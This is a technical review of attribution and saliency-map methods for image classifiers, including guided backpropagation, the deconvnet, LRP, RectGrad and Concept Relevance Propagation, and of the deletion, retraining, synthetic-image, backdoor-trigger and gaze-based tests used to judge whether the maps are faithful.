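A third line of criticism asks whether these methods would be right even if they depended properly on the chosen unit. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, took it from brain imaging, where researchers already knew that the weights of a linear classifier can be a poor guide to the signal it detects. In Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, the argument becomes an example with two pixels:

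$$x = y\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + \epsilon\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The model should recover the value $y$, which only the first pixel contains. The distractor $\epsilon$ is irrelevant to the task but is added to both pixels. A linear model with weights $w = (1, -1)$ recovers $y$ exactly, because subtracting the second pixel from the first cancels the distractor. With $y = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 2$, the pixels are 2.5 and 2, and the output is 0.5.

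This model contains no ReLU, so the plain gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation all return $(1, -1)$. The map gives the second pixel as much weight as the first, although the second contains no information about $y$. If the distractor's direction changes to $(1, 2)$, the best weights, and therefore the map, become $(1, -\tfrac{1}{2})$, although the signal is still in the first pixel.

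Raising the second pixel by 1 does lower the output by 1, so $(1, -1)$ correctly describes what the model computes. But it is a wrong answer to the question Zeiler and Fergus asked, which was what input pattern caused the activation. Answering that requires knowledge of the data as well as the weights.

The weights can also point in the same direction as the signal, which happens if the distractor is at right angles to it. Purely random noise has no direction that a model could cancel, and it tends to push the weights towards the signal's direction. So Kindermans and colleagues had to find out which case applies to real networks. For each unit in VGG-16, they estimated the signal in its input, subtracted it, and tested how well a linear function of the remainder could still predict the unit's output. If the estimate is good, no linear function of the remainder can predict the output.

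Taking a unit's weights as the direction of the signal worked somewhat in the first layer, but did little better than a random direction in higher layers. Directions learned from the covariance between a unit's inputs and its output did much better in all layers. The test examines hidden units one at a time and doesn't run guided backpropagation or the deconvnet from end to end, but it contradicts the assumption that both methods rely on at every layer, that a unit's weights show what it detected.

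The finding doesn't explain why the pictures look like the photograph. As Nie and colleagues point out, all three methods give the same result in a linear model, so the model can't explain the differences between them. The two theories are still compatible. A single unit passes back its weights, which may look nothing like the patch, but the sum over many active units can resemble it, as it does with random filters.

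Kindermans and colleagues' remedy, PatternNet, replaces the weights with the learned directions during the backward pass. It recovers the signal in the two-pixel example, but Sixt and colleagues found that it was among the methods that lost the starting signal fastest. Correcting the direction for each unit therefore did not make the whole map specific to the unit it started from.

### Do the maps show the information a network uses?

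*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* accepts that the maps resemble the input but interprets them more favourably, as showing the input information that the network used in its decision rather than a score for each pixel. The paper covers guided backpropagation, positive-only LRP and two related methods, but not the deconvnet.

Its central quantity is alignment, the cosine between the map $R$ and the image $x$:

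$$\alpha(R, x) = \frac{R \cdot x}{\lVert R \rVert\,\lVert x \rVert}$$

Consider one layer without biases. Let $a$ be the activations that enter it, $w_j$ the weights of unit $j$ and $r_j$ the signal that arrives at that unit from above. The plain gradient passes down the sum of $r_j w_j$ over the active units, and its product with $a$ is

$$a \cdot \sum_j r_j w_j = \sum_j r_j\,(w_j \cdot a)$$

For an active unit, $w_j \cdot a$ is the unit's activation and therefore positive, so removing the terms with negative $r_j$ can only raise the sum. This effect defines the paper's negative filtering rule. The deconvnet doesn't fit the definition in general, because it also lets signals through inactive units, for which $w_j \cdot a$ is zero or negative.

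The small network with pixels $(2, 1)$ from the explanation of the ReLU rules shows the effect. For output $A$, the plain gradient $(1, -1)$ has an alignment of 0.32 with the input, and the guided backpropagation map $(1, 0)$ has an alignment of 0.89. For output $B$, the gradient's alignment is −0.14, while the guided backpropagation map's is still 0.89.

For a random network with one hidden layer, the paper proves the same result as Nie and colleagues under a milder condition: the weights must favour no direction, but they needn't be normally distributed. It also proves that if the hidden units' weight vectors are at right angles to each other and equally long, a signal arriving at the hidden layer produces a better copy of the input when it matches the layer's activations than when it is random. So alignment in an upper layer improves alignment in the layer below, and the copy gets better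 as the signal moves down. Random weights in the upper layers don't interrupt this process, which would explain why randomising them changes so little.

The experiments on VGG-16 support this mechanism. Alignment rose in both the random and the trained network as the negative filtering rule replaced the plain gradient in more layers, starting from the top. Alignment was clearly lower in the trained network, whose weights also met the theorem's conditions less well. The theory is therefore less exact for trained networks, which are the ones people want to explain.

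The paper also presents three experiments as evidence that it predicts the maps better than earlier theories, and they are uneven:

- Weights from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1 gave a worse copy than normally distributed ones, while another distribution without a preferred direction did about as well as the normal one. The paper counts this against Nie and colleagues. But their theorem only states that normal weights are sufficient for a copy, so it predicts nothing about other weights. It is also doubtful that the uniform weights failed because they favour certain directions. For a patch of 27 values, none of which dominates, independent uniform weights should have almost the same masked average as normal ones.
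- Setting most of the upper layers' weights to zero removed much of the picture, whereas randomising them did not. The paper counts this against Sixt and colleagues. Their theorem, however, excludes matrices with zero columns and columns at right angles, which are what such deletions tend to produce, and it never covered guided backpropagation.
- Binder and colleagues had argued that large activations keep dominating a network after its upper weights become random. In the new experiment, maps from only the largest 10% of activations and maps from only the smallest 10% of the nonzero ones became equally well aligned when the backward pass started high in the network. This is good evidence that alignment doesn't depend on large activations.

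To test whether the maps contain the information behind a decision, the paper feeds them back into the network as images. It measures how much the weighted features before the last layer differ from those of the original photograph. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the guided backpropagation maps from a ResNet-18 with 92.47% accuracy fell into two groups, one whose features stayed close to the original and one whose features changed a lot. The network classified the original photographs correctly more often in the first group.

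This shows that the maps keep something the network can use, at least for some images, but not that they isolate what the network did use. Objects with clear outlines may be easier to classify both as photographs and as line drawings, in which case an ordinary edge detector's output would produce the same two groups. The paper compares its measure with versions that delete low-scoring pixels, but not with an edge detector.

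On this account, the maps can still serve as rough pictures of what a network retains from its input. In networks with a backdoor, which have learned to give a chosen answer whenever a planted pattern appears, the guided backpropagation maps highlighted the pattern. A viewer can also learn something about the lower layers of a trained network when its map omits the background. But a random network's map contains nearly the whole photograph, even though its decision is meaningless. And if the maps for "cat" and "bed" are the same, they can't show what led the network to answer "cat" in particular.

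To study why a network mistook a magnifying glass for a bathtub, the paper starts the backward pass from all the activations of one layer at once, then repeats this for successively higher layers. Colour and background fade from the resulting images, while a drain and a human figure remain. This may help locate the layer where the network lost information about the magnifying glass, but it doesn't explain any particular neuron or class.

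## How do they score when the right answer is known or can be tested?

Even if a guided backpropagation map partly copies the photograph, it may still mark the pixels the network used, because the copied part may be the object that determined the network's answer. Researchers can check this without relying on a viewer's impression by deleting the highlighted pixels and seeing how the classifier's output changes. They can also build images or networks for which they know the relevant pixels in advance, or compare the map with where people look.

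### Deleting the highlighted pixels

If a map ranks the parts of a photograph correctly, destroying the top-ranked parts should lower the class score faster than destroying parts at random. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this idea into a general test. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced them one after another with random values, in the order given by the map. After each step $k$ they recorded the score $f$ of the class that the network had originally predicted. The result is the average fall in the score over $L$ steps:

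$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the average over all photographs. If a score starts at 10 and falls to 6, 4 and 3, the average fall is $(0 + 4 + 6 + 7)/4 = 4.25$. If another map takes the score from 10 to 9, 8 and 3, the average fall is only 2.5. Maps therefore score higher on this measure when they put the most important squares first.

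Samek and colleagues compared the deconvnet, the plain gradient and LRP on 5,040 photographs from each of three collections, replacing up to 15.7% of each photograph. The deconvnet clearly beat a random order and came second to LRP, which they had helped to develop. The plain gradient did worse than a random order on one of the collections, SUN397. They did not test guided backpropagation, but it beat the plain gradient in Binder and colleagues' later blurring test. According to *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, modified backpropagation methods generally perform very well on such tests.

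These are real successes, but a random order is easy to beat. An edge detector would probably beat it too, because the main object in most photographs has more edges than the background, but Samek and colleagues did not test one. They also counted a small file size in a map's favour, because a good map should contain little noise. The deconvnet's maps of ImageNet photographs averaged 164 kilobytes, compared with 177 for the plain gradient, but a blank image would compress better than either.

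A more basic difficulty is that the score may fall either because the squares of random noise removed information the network needs, or because a photograph with such squares is unlike anything the network was trained on.

### Deleting the pixels and training again

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these two causes with a procedure they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They ranked the pixels of every training and test photograph, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour, and trained new ResNet-50 networks from scratch on the altered photographs. If the new networks still classify well, the replaced pixels held little information that the remaining ones lacked.

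When Hooker and colleagues deleted a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on such photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the original network's drop came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

They also checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative. They deleted inputs in the order given by a bad ranking, which put the 12 useless inputs first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but when they retrained the model it stayed level until the deletions reached the informative inputs.

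For photographs, the controls were a random ranking and the Sobel filter, an edge detector. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy on Birdsnap (bird photographs) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). On the unaltered photographs, the networks reached 66.65% for Birdsnap and 84.54% for Food-101. A better method gives lower accuracy in the columns for deleted pixels and higher accuracy in the columns for kept pixels, where all but the top 10% were replaced.

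| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 10% deleted | Birdsnap, top 90% deleted | Birdsnap, top 10% kept | Food-101, top 10% deleted | Food-101, top 90% deleted | Food-101, top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.11 | 38.12 | 37.24 | 80.66 | 68.37 | 68.13 |
| Sobel edge filter | 59.73 | 44.33 | 44.81 | 81.17 | 69.58 | 69.08 |
| Plain gradient | 62.12 | 56.08 | 57.51 | 83.79 | 78.36 | 78.82 |
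| Guided backpropagation | 58.47 | 59.76 | 62.59 | 80.06 | 75.69 | 77.31 |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that guided backpropagation, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients are no better than a random ranking. For guided backpropagation, this is true at 30% deletion and above. At 10%, it did slightly better than both controls on both collections, a result their summary omits.

With guided backpropagation on Birdsnap, accuracy was higher after the deletion of 90% of the pixels (59.76%) than after the deletion of half (55.47%). The likely reason is that Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed values. Guided backpropagation maps have negative values beside positive ones along edges, so the lowest-ranked 10% are strongly negative pixels that trace the same outlines, rather than unimportant ones. Keeping the top 10% and keeping the bottom 10% gave similar accuracies, as one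 would expect if both sets outline the bird.

Squaring the values before ranking makes strongly negative pixels count as important. Hooker and colleagues found that this improved guided backpropagation's result at 90% deletion by about 8 percentage points, and that squared maps did slightly better than random. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* found the same effect with absolute values. Part of the poor result therefore comes from how the researchers ranked the pixels.

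The results for kept pixels are much more favourable. With only the 10% of pixels that guided backpropagation ranked highest, the networks reached 62.59% accuracy on Birdsnap, close to their accuracy on whole photographs. The edge filter's top 10% gave 44.81%. Hooker and colleagues give these results little weight because the methods they tested scored so similarly. But the large margin over the edge filter suggests that the maps contain information that simple edge detection doesn't provide.

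A method can do very well when its pixels are kept and very badly when they are deleted because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually alike. If a map selects thin, scattered lines, deleting them does little harm, since a network can fill in the missing pixels from those next to them. Keeping only those lines preserves a sample of the whole object. A map that selects one compact area has an advantage when its pixels are deleted and a disadvantage when they are kept.

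Results on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing the pixels chosen by guided backpropagation did not lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone, while Grad-CAM and three other methods identified pixels whose loss mattered. The paper suggests that Grad-CAM may have benefited from its smooth maps. The paper's own method scored about as well as Grad-CAM once its maps were smoothed too. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found Grad-CAM significantly better on CIFAR-10. Guided backpropagation scored about the same there as RectGrad, a version of it that lets fewer signals through.

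Hooker and colleagues obtained their largest drops in accuracy by averaging the squared maps of 15 noisy copies of each photograph. When the maps came from guided backpropagation, deleting the top-ranked 90% of pixels left an accuracy of 5.21% on Birdsnap. They observed that deleting pixels this way tends to remove whole objects, which neighbouring pixels can't replace. The drop is therefore good evidence that the averaged map locates the bird, but weaker evidence of which features of the bird matter.

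*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) argues that retrained networks can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a map traces the outline of a bird, the deleted pixels form a bird-shaped line in the average colour, which the retrained network can learn to recognise. This may lower guided backpropagation's score more than most methods' scores, because its maps have sharp outlines. The same cue would raise its score when the pixels it highlights are kept instead of deleted.

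Retraining also means that ROAR tests a new network, which may rely on features that the original ignored. Suppose a classifier recognises a species only by its beak, and the map correctly highlights the beak. A network trained on photographs without beaks can learn to use the wings instead and lose no accuracy. The map would then score badly on ROAR even though it was faithful. Deletion without retraining tests the original network, but on images that it was never trained to handle.

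### Images built around a known answer

Researchers can avoid deletion by building images in which they decide what separates the classes. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) placed Tetris-like shapes made of four blocks on 64 by 64 pixel backgrounds of random noise, smoothed noise or ImageNet photographs. A network had to distinguish a T shape from an L shape or, in one task, recognise whether the two shapes had the same or opposite brightness. Only the shapes' pixels were relevant to the label, so any value elsewhere in the map counted as a false positive.

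One measure is the share of a map's total value that falls on the relevant pixels. For example, a map with a total of 30 on the shape and 70 on the background scores 0.3. A second measure is how far the values would have to move to cover the shapes.

Clark and colleagues compared sixteen explanation methods and discussed four in detail: LIME, LRP, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. None of these four is guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, but the edge-detector baseline is relevant to both. On smoothed backgrounds, a Laplace filter, which marks edges without using any network, beat nearly all the explanation methods when the shapes could appear anywhere and in any orientation, and again in the task with two shapes.

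A method that outlines objects could therefore score well here without depending on the network. Clark and colleagues warn that the movable shapes stood out from their backgrounds more strongly than objects usually do in photographs. This makes the task easy for an edge detector, so a good score is weak evidence for guided backpropagation.

The smoothed backgrounds were difficult for a different reason. Smoothing makes neighbouring background pixels similar, so a network can use the pixels beside a shape to estimate the brightness behind it and subtract that from the shape. Statisticians call inputs used this way suppressors, and the second pixel in Kindermans and colleagues' two-pixel example was one.

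Clark and colleagues count any importance given to a suppressor as an error. This standard suits someone who wants to know which pixels are related to the label, but not someone who wants to know what the network computes. They also acknowledge that a network may use only some of the relevant pixels. Knowing how the images were made therefore does not fully determine the right explanation of a particular network.

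### Planted triggers and spurious cues

Researchers have more control over the network when they plant a trigger, or backdoor. They add a small pattern to some training images and label all of those images with the same class. If the trained network gives that class whenever the pattern appears, and its usual answer otherwise, the pattern must be causing the change. A map for the planted class should highlight the pattern.

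Guided backpropagation passed an informal version of this test in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors*, where its maps showed the planted patterns. But a sharp-edged patch would also show up in an edge detector's output. A useful control would put the same patch on the same photograph and make the map with a network never trained on the trigger. If the patch is just as bright, its brightness has nothing to do with the backdoor. One could also start the backward pass from the photograph's original class. The patch doesn't support that class, so a map that highlights the patch just as strongly has failed to distinguish the two classes.

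The main practical reason to want such maps is to find accidental triggers. A network trained on X-rays, for example, might learn to recognise the metal marker that one hospital places in the corner of its images, instead of the disease. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors* credits modified backpropagation with finding such spurious correlations. That claim covers a family of methods that includes LRP, so it doesn't show what guided backpropagation achieved by itself.

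An edge detector would also outline the metal marker, and an attentive doctor might become suspicious on seeing it. But it would outline the ribs, the collarbones and any tubes too, without showing which of these the network used. A guided backpropagation map that showed little besides the marker would be more informative, especially if a network with random weights gave a different map. Yona and Greenfeld's side-by-side pictures come close to this situation. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso that determined the label, whereas an edge detector would have outlined the baboon as well.

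The method is less promising for a smooth cue in the background, such as the snow behind the wolves, because its maps tend to highlight edges and foreground objects. The network may therefore rely on a spurious cue even when the map shows only the expected object. If a map does reveal a suspicious cue, it is worth following up, for example by covering the cue and checking whether the answer changes.

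### Agreement with human gaze

One comparison with human gaze covers three types of network, though it gives no scores for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet. Stefani and colleagues trained a convolutional ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a Vision Mamba network without any gaze data. They then compared the networks' attribution maps with eye-tracking records for three collections of images:

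- For birds, 25 people without special knowledge of birds looked for the features that distinguish one species from another.
- For chest X-rays, a single radiologist read 1,083 images.
- For faces, 20 people looked freely at 120 photographs of happy, sad and neutral expressions.

ResNet-50's explanation maps matched the gaze records best on birds and faces. On birds, its Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.74 with gaze, compared with 0.60 for the transformer's maps and 0.13 for Mamba's. But each type of network had its own explanation methods, so these differences may come from the methods as much as from the networks.

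The X-ray results show more clearly why agreement with people is a poor measure of faithfulness. The table includes two versions of the transformer, and in the frozen one, Stefani and colleagues kept nearly all the weights from earlier training on ordinary photographs. Jensen-Shannon similarity compares two maps as distributions over the image and equals 1 if they are identical.

| Network and explanation method | Classification accuracy | Jensen-Shannon similarity to gaze | Correlation with gaze |
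|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 78.50% | 0.545 | 0.152 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 78.50% | 0.737 | 0.352 |
| Transformer, ViTLRP | 81.31% | 0.482 | 0.162 |
| Frozen transformer, ViTLRP | 73.83% | 0.653 | −0.043 |
| Mamba, MambaLRP | 63.55% | 0.821 | −0.011 |

Jensen-Shannon similarity to the radiologist's gaze was highest for the least accurate network and lowest for the most accurate one. Freezing the transformer increased this similarity but lowered the accuracy and the correlation. The two ResNet-50 rows show results for different explanation methods applied to the same network, and their agreement with gaze differs considerably.

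Stefani and colleagues interpret Mamba's scores as a sign that its maps cover the right region with the wrong intensities. But a map that contains no information can also have high similarity. If the radiologist's gaze is spread evenly over half the image, a flat map has a Jensen-Shannon similarity of 0.69. The tables include no flat map or central blob for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of any score reflects the network.

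Agreement with gaze measures plausibility, or how reasonable an explanation looks to people. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computed, and the network may have used something that people ignore. On the faces, people looked mainly at the nose and the area around the eyes, while ResNet-50's maps emphasised the mouth and cheeks. If the network recognises smiles by the mouth, those maps should differ from the gaze of the viewers, who had not been asked to identify the expression. Similarly, a map highlighting the wolf would match human gaze better than one highlighting the snow, even if the classifier relied on the snow.

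Stefani and colleagues say explicitly that they are not ranking networks by how human-like they are. Experts' marks have the same limitation as gaze, whether they outline an object or identify the ECG segments that Ragonesi and colleagues' expert considered relevant. Guided backpropagation would probably do well on such tests when both it and the expert select the prominent object, but this would not show what the network had used.

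### Could the same tests work for hidden units?

All the scores above concern the classes a network outputs. Only some of the tests would be easy to adapt to a hidden unit.

To use the deletion test on a hidden unit, the researcher only has to record the unit's activity instead of the class score. Zeiler and Fergus did something similar with their grey square, but they did not delete regions in the order given by the map or compare the result with a random order. The random order should include only regions inside the unit's receptive field, since deleting anything outside it can't affect the unit and would make the baseline too easy to beat.

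A second hidden unit would make the test much more informative. The researcher could delete the pixels highlighted for unit A and measure the activity of both A and B, then do the same with the pixels highlighted for B. If each picture is specific to its unit, deleting the pixels highlighted for one unit should affect that unit more than the other. If the two pictures are nearly the same, as Mahendran and Vedaldi found for deep layers, the test will show no such difference.

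Retraining doesn't work as a test for hidden units, because a network trained from a new random start has no unit known to correspond to the old one. Synthetic images establish which pixels determine the label, but a hidden unit may respond to only one corner of the shape, or to the background. To know the right answer for a hidden unit, a researcher could set its weights by hand, for example so that it responds only to a vertical bar, and then check whether the method's picture shows the bar when other shapes are present.

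## Can the methods be repaired, and what replaces them?

Researchers have tried to repair backward explanations by changing the starting signal, the ReLU rule or the route the signal takes through the network. Other methods avoid a modified backward pass. Most tests concern class scores, and only a few concern hidden units.

### Subtracting what the maps have in common

Maps for different units can have a large part in common and differ only slightly. In the earlier example of repeated multiplication, two unrelated starting signals became $(14, 13)$ and $(13, 14)$ after three steps. Both contain at least 13 at each position. Subtracting the second from the first removes this shared part and leaves $(1, -1)$. Setting the negative value to zero gives $(1, 0)$, which is the first starting signal.

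*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to class scores. The basic method, excitation backpropagation, sends the signal only through positive weights, in proportion to each weight times the activation of its input. For a logit such as "elephant", the paper also constructs an opposing "non-elephant" unit by reversing the sign of every weight leading into the logit. The contrastive map is the elephant map minus the non-elephant map.

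They tested the maps with a pointing game, in which the brightest pixel has to lie on an object of the named class. The table shows the accuracy for GoogLeNet on difficult photographs, where the object is small and an object of another class is also present. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 42.6%. CAM (class activation mapping) is the predecessor of Grad-CAM.

| Method | Ordinary map | After subtraction |
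|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet, improved version | 49.4% | 67.7% |
| Plain gradient | 61.4% | blank map |
| CAM | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| Excitation backpropagation | 60.4% | 72.3% |

The deconvnet gained 18 percentage points, so its maps must contain some information about the class besides the shared part. The plain gradient gained nothing because reversing the weights only reverses its sign, so its two maps of absolute values are identical and cancel.

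Subtraction can also restore evidence that guided backpropagation discards. In the small network from the explanation of the ReLU rules, guided backpropagation gave the map $(1, 0)$ for both outputs, $A$ and $B$. Starting from $-A$ and $-B$ gives $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 3)$. Subtracting these maps from the originals gives $(1, -1)$ and $(1, -3)$, which are the plain gradients. This happens in any network with one hidden layer, because the pass from the negated output carries the signals that the backward ReLU removed from the original pass. In a deeper network, the ReLUs further down remove signals from both passes, so the difference is no longer the gradient.

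Rescaling can undo the benefit. Zhang and colleagues had to rescale the two deconvnet maps to the same total before subtracting them. In the small network, this would turn $(0, 3)$ into $(0, 1)$, and $A$ and $B$ would have the same map again.

Gu and colleagues applied subtraction to LRP and extended it to hidden units. They chose eight units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer that were active for a photograph the network classified as a toyshop. These units all receive input from the whole image, so differences between their maps can't come from different receptive fields. Ordinary LRP gave nearly the same map for all eight. The contrastive maps highlighted a toy lion for one unit, a gorilla for another and a monkey for a third.

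Gu and colleagues then covered the brightest patch in each unit's map and measured the activity of all eight units. The unit whose patch was covered usually lost the most activity. Pictures of hidden units from guided backpropagation and the deconvnet have lacked this kind of test. The result makes contrastive LRP one of the few methods with direct evidence of unit selectivity, but that evidence is limited. Two of the eight units had similar maps, and they found that many other active units shared maps too.

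Subtraction also removes real evidence that supports both classes. If a network recognises zebras and elephants partly by their legs, the contrastive map for "zebra" may leave out the legs. This makes the method poor at outlining whole objects. When Zhang and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around the main object in ImageNet photographs, the contrastive version failed on 57.0% and the ordinary version on 38.7%.

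Sixt and colleagues raise a more basic objection, arguing that subtraction does not fix the loss of the starting signal. In the multiplication example, the sum of a signal's two values reaches about 59,000 after ten steps, while their difference is still 1. Subtraction can recover this difference only while rounding and other errors are smaller than the difference itself. Sixt and colleagues expect contrastive excitation backpropagation to become insensitive to the class again in networks with more fully connected layers.

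### A stricter rule at the ReLU

Guided backpropagation lets a positive signal through at full strength however weakly the unit responded to the photograph. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, proposed a stricter rule called the rectified gradient, or RectGrad. For a unit with activation $a$ and incoming signal $R$, it passes on

$$R \cdot [\,aR > \tau\,]$$

If two units have activations of 0.1 and 5 and both receive a signal of 1, guided backpropagation passes both signals. RectGrad with $\tau = 1$ passes only the signal at the second unit. At the pixels, RectGrad multiplies the result by the pixel values and removes anything negative. With $\tau = 0$, the result equals guided backpropagation multiplied by the pixel values, because $aR$ is positive only if the activation $a$ and the signal $R$ are both positive.

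An experiment on CIFAR-10 motivated the threshold. Kim and colleagues replaced the upper left corner of every training image with random noise that carried no information about the label. The plain gradient of the trained network was still nonzero there. They call such maps untruthful and blame irrelevant features that pass through the ReLUs. But the gradient measures sensitivity, and a network's output can change slightly in response to uninformative noise. The map may therefore have described the network correctly while failing to show what was useful for the task.

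Kim and colleagues set $\tau$ in each layer to a percentile of that layer's products $aR$. For photographs of a cabbage butterfly, the maps hardly changed between the 20th and 80th percentiles, probably because most activations, and therefore most products, are zero. Between the 80th and 90th, the maps showed the butterfly with some flowers or grass. Above the 95th, they showed mainly the spots on its wings. The user's choice of percentile therefore affects whether the flowers appear to matter, and the method provides no way to tell which map is right.

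RectGrad's maps are cleaner, but they don't seem more selective. Kim and colleagues argue that Nie and colleagues' theory doesn't apply to RectGrad because the products aren't normally distributed and the threshold varies between layers, but this shows only that one proof fails for RectGrad. They also found that the maps changed when they altered photographs to fool the network, but the forward masks changed too, as in Nie and colleagues' panda test.

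RectGrad failed when Sixt and colleagues tested it at the recommended 98th percentile. Its maps for the correct class and for a random logit were almost identical, and randomising the later layers barely changed them. RectGrad could also start from a hidden unit, since its rule is the same at every layer, but these tests only covered explanations of class scores. With a threshold of zero or more, RectGrad also discards all negative evidence, as guided backpropagation does.

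### Following a decision through one hidden channel

A picture of a hidden neuron leaves open whether the neuron mattered to the decision, and a picture of a decision doesn't show which hidden features the network used. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, connect the two. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) is a version of LRP that works in four steps:

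1. Run the photograph through the network and start with the score of one class as the relevance to be divided up.
2. Carry the relevance down to a chosen hidden layer. If input $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to unit $j$, and all the contributions to $j$ add up to $z_j$, then $i$ receives the share $z_{ij}/z_j$ of the relevance $R_j$.
3. Keep the relevance of the chosen channel and set that of every other channel in the layer to zero.
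4. Carry the remaining relevance down to the pixels by the same rule.

Guided backpropagation skips the first two steps and places a 1 at the hidden unit, so it never uses the layers above. In the small network, it gives the map $(0, 1)$ for $h_2$, because the second pixel excites that unit. CRP with the rule above gives $(0, -1)$ if it starts from output $A$ and $(0, -3)$ if it starts from $B$. These maps show that the second pixel acts on the outputs through $h_2$, which lowers $B$ three times as strongly as $A$.

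In one VGG-16, Achtibat and colleagues used CRP to distinguish several channels that all responded to buttons and keys and seemed, from their activations, to have the same role. For a photograph of a remote control, CRP gave positive relevance to two channels for round buttons and negative relevance to a channel for keyboard keys. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed.

They also select example photographs in which a channel had the most relevance for a class, instead of those that excite it most. For one channel that the network used to recognise safes, the photographs that excited it most suggested that it detected white strokes. The most relevant photographs showed that the network used it to detect writing, including watermarks on photographs of safes, whistles and screws. The channel also helped the network recognise spider webs and a puma's whiskers, so deleting it would have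 harmed legitimate uses.

In a user study, participants used explanations to judge whether a black border around an image had influenced the classifier. With CRP maps and example photographs, they were right in 89.1% of cases where it had and 72.6% where it hadn't. Grad-CAM came second, with 74.9% and 52.6%. Participants using Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing, although they were the most confident. CRP was rated the least clear method. The example photographs may explain part of CRP's advantage, since users of the other methods saw only attribution maps. The study did not include guided backpropagation.

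CRP has the same weaknesses as LRP. With the common positive-only rules, the signal below the chosen channel can still lose its starting direction, as Gu and colleagues' eight nearly identical LRP maps for fully connected units suggest. Convolutional channels should be less affected, because a channel's relevance starts at the positions where it was active. Sixt and colleagues examined an LRP variant that behaves like the gradient in the fully connected layers and uses mostly positive relevance in the convolutional ones. In VGG-16, the upper layers could change how bright each region of the variant's map was, but not which details stood out within it. If CRP behaves similarly, its maps are better evidence of where a channel mattered than of which edges or textures it used there. Achtibat and colleagues also acknowledge that several channels may encode one concept together.

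### Comparing a hidden unit with a reference image

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT explain the difference between a unit's activity for the photograph and its activity for a reference image, which is often completely black. For a hidden unit $h$, Integrated Gradients moves from the reference $x'$ to the photograph $x$ in $M$ steps and averages the plain gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{\,x' + \frac{m}{M}(x - x')}$$

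Integrated Gradients counts negative gradients in full, and with enough steps its pixel values add up to $h(x) - h(x')$. Guided backpropagation has neither property, but it needs only one backward pass, while Integrated Gradients usually needs 50 to 300. DeepLIFT also needs only one. It replaces each rate of change with the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the reference.

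Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, use both methods to explain groups of hidden units. They first look for a set of units in the layer before the logits that guarantees the prediction. As long as these units keep their values, the predicted class stays the same whatever values the other units take between 0 and 1. They drop units from the set until removing another would break the guarantee. Then they make a map for each remaining unit, multiply it by the unit's weight to the predicted class, and add up the maps.

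In a network that distinguished cats, dogs and birds, the selected sets contained on average between 354 and 434 of the 512 units, depending on the order in which the search dropped them. That is at least two thirds of the layer, so the explanation doesn't isolate a few concepts. The guarantee also requires bounded activations, which ReLUs don't provide, so Hoarau and colleagues ended the convolutional part of their network with a sigmoid. The guarantee covers only the hidden units, so the bright pixels in the final map might not be enough to produce the same prediction.

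The choice of reference can hide what excited a unit. With a black reference, both methods assign zero to black pixels, even when darkness activates the unit, as in the earlier example $h = \max(2 - x, 0)$. With a bright reference of $x' = 2$, they assign a black pixel the unit's full activity of 2.

DeepLIFT has the stronger test record of these replacements, since it was the only modified backpropagation method to pass Sixt and colleagues' tests. But those tests did not start from a chosen hidden neuron, so they support DeepLIFT's maps of hidden neurons only indirectly.

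### Checks that change the image

Attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Changing the image and measuring the response is an independent check that works for both hidden units and class scores.

Occlusion is the simplest such check, but it needs many forward passes. Moving a 16-pixel square across a 224 by 224 pixel photograph in steps of 8 pixels takes 729 passes. An analyst comparing units can use the same passes for all of them, because each pass computes every hidden unit and every logit.

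The result depends on what covers the pixels. Zhang and Günther (2026) point out in *FAME* that black squares and noise add sharp edges that the network may respond to, while blurring may leave enough information for the network to recognise the object. They instead use the true gradient to change the image. For one position in the last feature maps, they alter the photograph in 500 small steps that push the activations of all channels at that position towards zero. The pixels that change most form the map.

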